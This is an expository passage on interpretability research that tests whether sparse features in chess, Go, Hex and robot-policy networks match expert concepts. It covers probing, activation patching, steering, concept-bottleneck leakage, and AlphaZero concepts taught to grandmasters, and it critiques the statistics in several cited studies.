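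The distinction matters less if the expert concept is itself about the agent's next action. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) separated "state" concepts for robot policies, such as "the bowl is grasped", from "decision" concepts, such as "the gripper closes next". They fixed the list of concepts before looking at any activations. They named a feature after a concept if the concept was nearly always true when the feature fired and the feature fired in enough of the cases where the concept was true. The feature kept the name only if both conditions also held in new episodes.

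For decision concepts, they then held a single feature at a fixed multiple of its highest value while the robot policy ran. In OpenVLA, this usually made the arm move as the concept's name describes. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of the same magnitude did not steer the arm.

This is the strongest evidence covered here that a single feature with an expert name can control an agent. Holding "the arm goes down next" at a high value shows that the feature can send the arm down, but the policy might usually lower the arm without relying on it. Ahmed and colleagues would need to test this by removing the feature during ordinary downward movements. The result may also not apply to state concepts. A feature for a grasped bowl affects behaviour only through the policy's choice of action, so other features have more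 opportunity to determine that action instead.

### Knowledge that an agent doesn't act on

Behavioural tests check whether the agent acts as though it has the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined these tests with whole-layer probes for an AlphaZero agent that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One of the nine concepts studied was the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can take the other and stay connected. Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards for each concept they tested behaviourally. On the boards for concepts such as the bridge, the agent would win if it responded correctly and lose if it didn't.

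By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for bridges and for the other patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. It filled such cells in about a quarter of the tests, and probes also recovered this concept less well. But filling a dead cell does no harm when the game is already decided, so the agent might fill the cell even if it recognises it as dead.

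These tests can't link the behaviour to a particular feature. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not check whether a failure to represent a concept on a given board led to a mistake on that board. All the winning tests also involved blocking an opponent who was about to win, so a general habit of blocking might be enough to pass. The agent's search also began to pass the tests before its network did, and before probes could recover the concepts well. An agent that searches can therefore use a bridge correctly because its search has tried the moves, whatever its features represent.

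*Playing Dumb* gives a clearer case of information that an agent has but doesn't use. In it, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human player of a given rating would make. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the network chose a serious mistake when set to a low rating and the best move when set to a high one. They labelled 172 concepts, mostly about which pieces were under attack, and trained whole-layer probes at 11 rating levels. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still 93% accurate at the lowest.

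To test whether the low-rated network's activations were enough to choose good moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. They trained a separate version for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the final layer only on activations from the highest rating, the share at the lowest ratings still reached 80.0%. So the activations contained most of what the network needed to find the better move.

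They also steered features from a dictionary of 16,384. They had chosen this version of the dictionary by how well its features matched 93 other labelled concepts. For each of the 71 concepts, they ranked features by how well each alone separated boards with the concept from boards without it, then multiplied the values of the top-ranked features by between 2 and 20. This table shows the results for ratings below 1200.

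| Intervention | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Amplifying random features | 16.3% |
| Amplifying matching features | 42.7% |
| Retraining the final layer | 82.8% |

Features that matched a concept could therefore influence moves related to it. But this isn't a single-feature result, because Jiao and colleagues amplified up to 20 features at a time and chose the number and strength that worked best on training positions. The random features used for comparison also probably changed the activation much less than the matching ones did, because most features in a sparse code are zero on any one board, and multiplying zero by 20 leaves zero. Random features that were active on the same boards would have made a fairer control.

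Even with a better control, amplifying the features would show only what they can do. To test whether a low rating causes mistakes by weakening these features, a researcher could copy their values from a high-rating run into a low-rating run on the same board and measure how much of the gap in behaviour between the two runs closes. That would be the rating's indirect effect through the features.

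### Look-ahead in Leela

The most detailed patching of a strong chess agent was done on Leela Chess Zero, whose network processes each of the 64 squares as a separate token. Jenner and co-authors found in 2024 that the network uses information about future moves. They changed a board slightly so that the best move no longer worked, then copied the activation for one square from the changed board into a run on the original. This resembles the test for other routes, because it replaces part of the network's information on a board where the concept is present. In puzzles, the probability of the correct move fell sharply when they replaced the activation for the square where the player's move after the current one would land.

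*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to longer sequences. Cruz found effects for the fifth move and, weakly, for the seventh, counting both players' moves. In positions with two equally good plans, disrupting the later move of one plan often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it were comparing the two plans.

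The results for the opponent's replies were different. Probes could recover information about where these moves would land, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect, except where a reply landed on the same square as one of the player's own moves. The network may still use the replies, because, as Cruz warns, patching can miss effects spread over many parts of the network. If several squares carry the reply and any one of them is enough, patching them one at a time will have no effect, just as with the redundant features $F$ and $G$.

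Even when information about future moves affects the network, it may not determine which move the network chooses. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the correct move but the final output favoured another. Of these puzzles, 87% involved sacrificing material, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

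The look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. Probes identified the player's following move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In one puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues cut the single connection that carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first, and the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The information therefore affected the move's probability but not which move ranked first. Measuring only the chosen move would miss this effect, and measuring only probabilities might exaggerate its importance.

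Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. They estimated which change to a late layer's activations would make the opponent's threats influence the network's play less, and applied that change. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in a held-out set. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

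This supports their explanation, but the intervention may have done more than remove an override. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so at least part of the gain probably came from making the network more aggressive in general, which would help in puzzles because the solution is often a sacrifice. The direction they used was an average gradient over the whole layer, not a feature from a dictionary. The result is evidence that a human concept can be used to find an effective change, even without a single feature that matches the concept.

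### Tracing many features at once

If an effect is spread over many features, researchers can try to map all of them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacements for the attention and MLP steps of a Leela network, then checked some of the resulting features against written chess rules. A feature in the first layer matched "the opponent has a knight here" perfectly. A feature for squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate had 67% precision but only 10% recall. Lin and colleagues attribute such low recall to feature splitting.

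To find out which features mattered for a move, they removed each feature's contribution and measured the change in the move's probability. They did the same between pairs of features to map how earlier features affect later ones. They call these measurements indirect effects, but each one is the effect of deleting a feature. To learn what share of a concept's effect the feature carries, they would also have to change the concept on the board and measure the total effect.

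Their main case is a position where White can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The map showed that information about the bishop on d3, which supports the queen's attack, reached the later features. It also showed features that gave too much weight to defensive duties involving the pawn on g2, and Lin and colleagues suggest that these lowered the probability of the checkmate. A list of matching features could not have provided this explanation, because the fault lay in how the network combined them. But one position can't show how often the same features cause mistakes. Comparing match scores with effects on play across many features and positions would show more directly whether good detectors matter more to the agent's play.

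### Hidden information in concept bottlenecks

One way to make sure behaviour depends on expert concepts is to build the agent around a concept bottleneck, in which later layers receive only features trained to equal named concepts, as in the hard version of the tag-playing robots. If the list of concepts is right, information about the pin can reach later layers only through the pin feature, but that feature can still carry other information too.

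Suppose a bottleneck feature takes these values:

| | Queen under attack | Queen safe |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop pinned | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bishop not pinned | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The feature takes a different value for each of the four combinations of pin and queen attack, so later layers can recover the queen attack perfectly and act on it. Even so, the feature looks like an almost pure pin feature by both measures. A cut-off at 0.5 identifies every pin, and if the two concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the feature predicts the pin with an R² of 0.98 and the queen attack with an R² of only 0.02.

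Researchers call this leakage. It happens because training rewards good play as well as accurate concepts. Moving the feature from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces accuracy very little, and if the queen attack isn't on the list of concepts, this may be the only way to pass useful information about it to the later layers. Under the strict test, the feature can be sufficient for the pin and have no rival route, but still fail on cargo.

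A researcher can test for leakage by replacing the feature's value with exactly 1 when there is a pin and 0 when there isn't. If the agent then responds differently to attacked queens, it was using the hidden information. An expert who corrects a concept at run time makes the same replacement, so corrections can in principle make an agent play worse. But the tag-playing robots did best with every concept corrected, so leakage probably wasn't essential to their play.

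Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 during training removes this channel, but the agent then can't represent uncertainty about a concept. Some leakage may also remain. With several concepts, the network can learn to signal to later layers by giving one concept the wrong value in certain situations, or by using a combination that never occurs on a real board. Training discourages this only to the extent that it penalises wrong concept values. Delfosse and colleagues' Atari agents avoid the problem by computing concepts with fixed formulas, which leave no room for an extra signal. That works only for concepts that someone can write as a formula over the agent's input.

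## What does the test miss when the agent's concepts are not the experts'?

A feature can pass the single-feature test only if it matches a concept already on the list of expert concepts. Sometimes adding a concept to the list fixes this. The Blackjack unit, for example, would pass if the list included "17 or more". The problem is harder to fix when a feature tracks a more accurate version of an expert concept, or a concept that no expert has.

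### Features that are more accurate than the label

AlphaZero provides a real example of the first kind. When McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's activations, the predictions differed sharply from Stockfish's actual score in positions where a player could immediately make an important capture. Stockfish's static evaluation applies its formulas to the board as it stands and leaves captures to the engine's search, so it can rate a position as level when one side is about to lose a queen. The probes' predictions seem to have reflected the possible capture, and the scoring counted this as an error.

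An invented example shows how much this could lower a single feature's score. Suppose Stockfish's static score has a standard deviation of 2 pawns. One feature equals that score in 90% of positions. In the other 10%, one side is about to lose its queen, and the feature correctly adds or subtracts 9 pawns. If these corrections are positive and negative equally often and are independent of the static score, they have a variance of $0.1 \times 81 = 8.1$. The feature then predicts the static score with an R² of only $4/(4+8.1) = 0.33$, while a feature that missed the queen losses, as the static score does, and matched that score in every position would have an R² of 1.

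The same thing could happen in Go, where a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These points are the group's liberties, and a short program can count them. But when two groups are racing to capture each other, strong players count the moves a capture would take. A group that encloses five empty points has five literal liberties there, but filling them takes eight moves, because the defender keeps capturing the stones placed inside. A stone caught in a ladder, a chase across the board that it can't escape, gains a liberty each time it runs but is captured anyway. A Go player could reasonably argue that a good network should count useful liberties, and such a network would do badly on a test that uses the literal count.

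Experts can repair both labels by scoring a chess position after the obvious captures and by counting the moves needed to capture a group. But first someone has to notice that the label is at fault. A single average score won't show this, so researchers have to look at the positions where the feature and the label disagree most, as McGrath and colleagues did.

### Looking for concepts that chess players lack

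Repairing labels can't help with a concept that no player has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such concepts and teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that must be useful for a task and contain nothing irrelevant, and they represent it as a direction in one layer's activations.

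To choose a layer, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent dimensions each set of activations occupied. The counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games in layer 19, and 6,771 and 6,544 in layer 23. The inputs differed by only two dimensions, with the human games higher. The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The evidence is fairly weak, because a count of dimensions is only a rough proxy for a count of concepts. AlphaZero's positions might also be more varied in nonlinear ways, which the input count doesn't measure.

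They then looked for positions where AlphaZero had learned something late in training. They compared two versions of the network that differed in playing strength by 75 Elo points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions where the two versions preferred different moves.

For each position, AlphaZero's search supplied a best line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ along which the best line scores higher than the inferior lines at every step:

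$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the best line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activation at the same depth in an inferior line that branches off at move $j$. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the total size of the entries, pushes most of them to zero. An all-zero direction would satisfy the condition as written, so the search must require a positive gap. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

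A direction that fits one position may not represent any concept. Layer 19 has 16,384 dimensions and one position supplies far fewer conditions, so some direction will nearly always satisfy them. The filters applied after the search therefore matter more than the search.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same direction separated good lines from bad ones. For the student network, they used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Requiring a student with so little agreement removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

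Students that trained on prototypes improved much more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken ordinary training 10,000 to 250,000 steps. However, they also improved more on random test positions. The prototypes may partly have been better training data for chess in general, which weakens the evidence that each direction captures one specific concept.

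The second filter asks whether the direction belongs to AlphaZero's games more than to human ones. Schut and colleagues built a set of basis directions from each collection of games and measured how well the first $k$ of them could rebuild $v$:

$$\text{Novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

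Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A direction that passes the second filter is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in grandmasters' games. Grandmasters could still understand an idea that they rarely get to play, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones such as sacrifices and long-term weaknesses.

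### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each solved a set of puzzles built from prototypes of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each grandmaster's puzzles covered different concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

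| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles would give at least about 0.32 by the usual formula. The average could still be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero, but a cruder test that uses only the direction of each change is inconclusive. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

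A bigger gap is that the grandmasters had no control group. Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster practised on AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the concept tested. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

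One concept shows how hard it is to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the advance, that sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

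Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, but they admit it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common. Their graph of how the new direction relates to labelled concepts links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. A test against a standard list would probably have found a weak match with "space" and missed whatever made these positions instructive.

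There is reasonable evidence that the best players can learn ideas from AlphaZero's play, and that directions in its activations can help select what to teach them. The evidence is weaker that any one direction represents a single new concept.

### A chess network whose later layers look less human

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the opposite kind of evidence, a failure to find human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without searching. They probed it for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network drifts towards "alien representations"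 as it gets closer to choosing a move.

The fall is large, and it appeared with all three kinds of probe. But several features of the experiment make the conclusion doubtful.

The labels came from a collection of 1,500 test positions, with about 100 for each concept. If each concept was tested on equal numbers of boards with and without it, an accuracy of 70% would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain a fall of 15 to 30 points. But 100 examples are few for training a probe on activations with 1,024 entries, and one of the three probes shows the effect. It read the activations for the whole input rather than for one token, and could in principle reproduce the results of the ordinary logistic probe, yet on standard chess it was 12 to 17 points less accurate on every concept. The information was in the activations but the probe failed to learn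 it, so a low score in layer 15 doesn't establish that the information has gone.

The high scores also need a baseline, and Lomasov and colleagues report no results for shuffled labels, an untrained network or the board itself. Layer 2 is very close to the input, so a probe there may be detecting facts about the board that the network has barely processed. The input also includes the chosen move, and a pawn push on the b-file strongly suggests that the position illustrates "advancement of the a, b and c pawns". Later layers have to judge how good the move is, so they may discard the details that made the early probes accurate. They would then contain less information about six human themes, but this wouldn't show that their concepts are alien to humans.

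Even the 85% figure depends on the method. It comes from a probe with no cut-off, so its accuracy is presumably the share of pairs of boards it orders correctly. Ordering pairs is easier than classifying boards one at a time. If the probe's values follow bell curves of equal width, ordering 84% of pairs correctly corresponds to classifying about 76% of boards correctly. The logistic probes scored between 71% and 82%.

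Lomasov and colleagues also tested 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in random order. They report that accuracy fell by 10–20% when probes trained on standard chess were applied to Chess960, and infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. But in their results table, the falls range from about 1 to 12 percentage points and average less than 8. Probes trained on Chess960 alone often did worse still. Lomasov and colleagues suggest this is because such positions are harder for the network to parse, but the small number of training examples is a simpler explanation.

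To argue that the network has alien concepts, one would need to find something in layer 15 that affects its moves, recurs across positions, and isn't explained by human concepts. Falling accuracy alone isn't enough. Schut and colleagues did look for something of that kind.

### How much should agents and people share?

Some researchers expect a large overlap between the agent's concepts and the experts'. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world favours certain summaries, so very different learners will arrive at many of the same ones. A standard example is temperature, which captures most of what matters about a gas's molecules to a distant observer, whatever the observer's purpose. On this view, a list of expert concepts is a good place to start because experts have already found many of the summaries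 an agent would find useful.

McGrath and colleagues' probing results fit this view, since AlphaZero never saw a human game. But the rules of chess make some concepts hard to avoid. Any strong player has to know whether the king is in check, so a match on that concept is weak evidence about concepts that leave more room for choice. A learner's limits and aims also affect which summaries are useful to it. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have habits about which ideas apply in which positions, whereas AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also say that human players try to exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, which AlphaZero has no reason to do. Human players and AlphaZero could share most of their concepts and still combine them differently.

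The hypothesis also gives no reason to expect a shared concept to have its own feature. AlphaZero could have a concept of king safety much like a grandmaster's but represent it across a hundred units.

Other researchers doubt that everything an agent "knows" takes the form of features. According to the strong feature hypothesis, it does, and each feature stands for one definite thing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a possible counterexample long before sparse autoencoders existed. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a useful guide to how the rival played, but no part of the rival program explicitly encoded that rule. The habit emerged from many parts working together. If some of a modern agent's habits are like this, no feature will match them, and neither a longer list nor a new vocabulary will help.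 An observer would have to find them by studying the agent's play.

### New words and new discoveries

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that machines have concepts and argue that human words often don't fit them. They propose inventing new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A good new word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be precise. This goes further than giving a feature an existing name, because the person has to learn the concept as well as the word.

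Their two demonstrations are more modest. One new word let them control the length of a language model's answers, and another produced more varied answers. People already understand length and variety, so these examples show that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine, but they are little evidence that one can convey a machine's concept to a person. That direction is harder, and it is the one that matters for AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas.

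Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still describe concepts in human language but don't limit them to a fixed list. They point out that sparse autoencoders have mostly been disappointing in tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. In one comparison across 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used dictionary features did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. In another, prompting and further training both steered a language model better than dictionary features did. The successes have come from tasks where the goal is to discover the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

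In one such case, a language model was writing a rhyming couplet, and a feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, was active before the model began that line. The same model appeared to add 36 and 59 partly with a feature for sums of roughly 40 and 50. Both features are easy to describe once seen, but few experts would have listed them beforehand.

This claim is narrower than it may seem. Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer to the question, even if they may understand it perfectly well once they see it. They also say that sparse autoencoders may still prove useful for known concepts. Their method can find concepts missing from the list, but it is still limited to concepts that ordinary language can describe. It could find a missing concept such as "17 or more" in Blackjack more easily than whatever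 connects AlphaZero's bishop move with its queen move.

Their argument implies that a dictionary can do badly on single-feature recoverability for the experts' list and still be worth searching. It also offers a way to check what the search finds. Once a researcher has described a candidate concept, they can label new data for it directly, without using the feature, which can reveal whether the feature was unreliable.

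### Why start with a known vocabulary?

The best defence of the experts' list is that experts can check it. They can tell whether a bishop is pinned without looking at the network, so they can discover that a feature thought to track pins doesn't. There is no similar way to check a claim that a feature represents something beyond human understanding. Anyone could make that claim about any feature that failed the test, including one that mixes pins with attacked queens for no good reason.

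Guessing that a low-scoring feature represents a new concept would also usually be wrong. Even familiar concepts can score low for many ordinary reasons, such as feature splitting. Even in a search designed to find new concepts, Schut and colleagues' filters rejected more than 98% of the candidates. A low score on the list is therefore weak evidence either that a feature has no clear meaning or that its meaning is new.

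But the defence only justifies using the list as a starting point. It is least convincing when the agent plays better than the experts who wrote the labels, because some of the disagreements between agent and experts will then be the experts' mistakes.

### What the alternatives can establish

Researchers can credit a feature that matches no concept on the experts' list in at least three ways. They can teach its concept to people, use it to predict behaviour, or coin a new word for it.

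Teaching shows that people can learn something from the examples and apply it to cases they haven't seen. It doesn't require a description of the concept, which makes it especially useful for ideas like AlphaZero's. Showing that people learned this concept, rather than just getting better at chess, requires a control group that studies equally difficult examples chosen with a random direction. Teaching is also hard to scale. Schut and colleagues could cover only 13 concepts with four of the world's best players, and people could fail to learn a concept because the lessons were poor or the time was too short.

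Predicting behaviour takes less work and can cover thousands of features. Suppose a program given every concept on the experts' list predicts the agent's next move correctly 60% of the time. Adding one feature raises this to 66%, while adding a random feature leaves it at 60%. The first feature has information about the agent's choices that the list lacks. It might still be an ordinary concept that somebody forgot to include, and only an intervention can show whether the agent uses it. The program's success also doesn't mean that any person understands the feature. To test that, people would have to make the predictions themselves after seeing examples of when the feature is high and low.

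A new word establishes the least by itself, because anyone can attach a word to a feature. The word is useful for discussing the concept and asking the agent for more or less of it. A reasonable test would be to teach the word to two groups of players, using different examples for each group, and see whether both apply it to the same new boards. If they do, those players can label positions without looking inside the network, and researchers can add the concept to the list of expert concepts. Schut and colleagues never asked their grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept, so it is unclear whether AlphaZero's concepts would pass this test.
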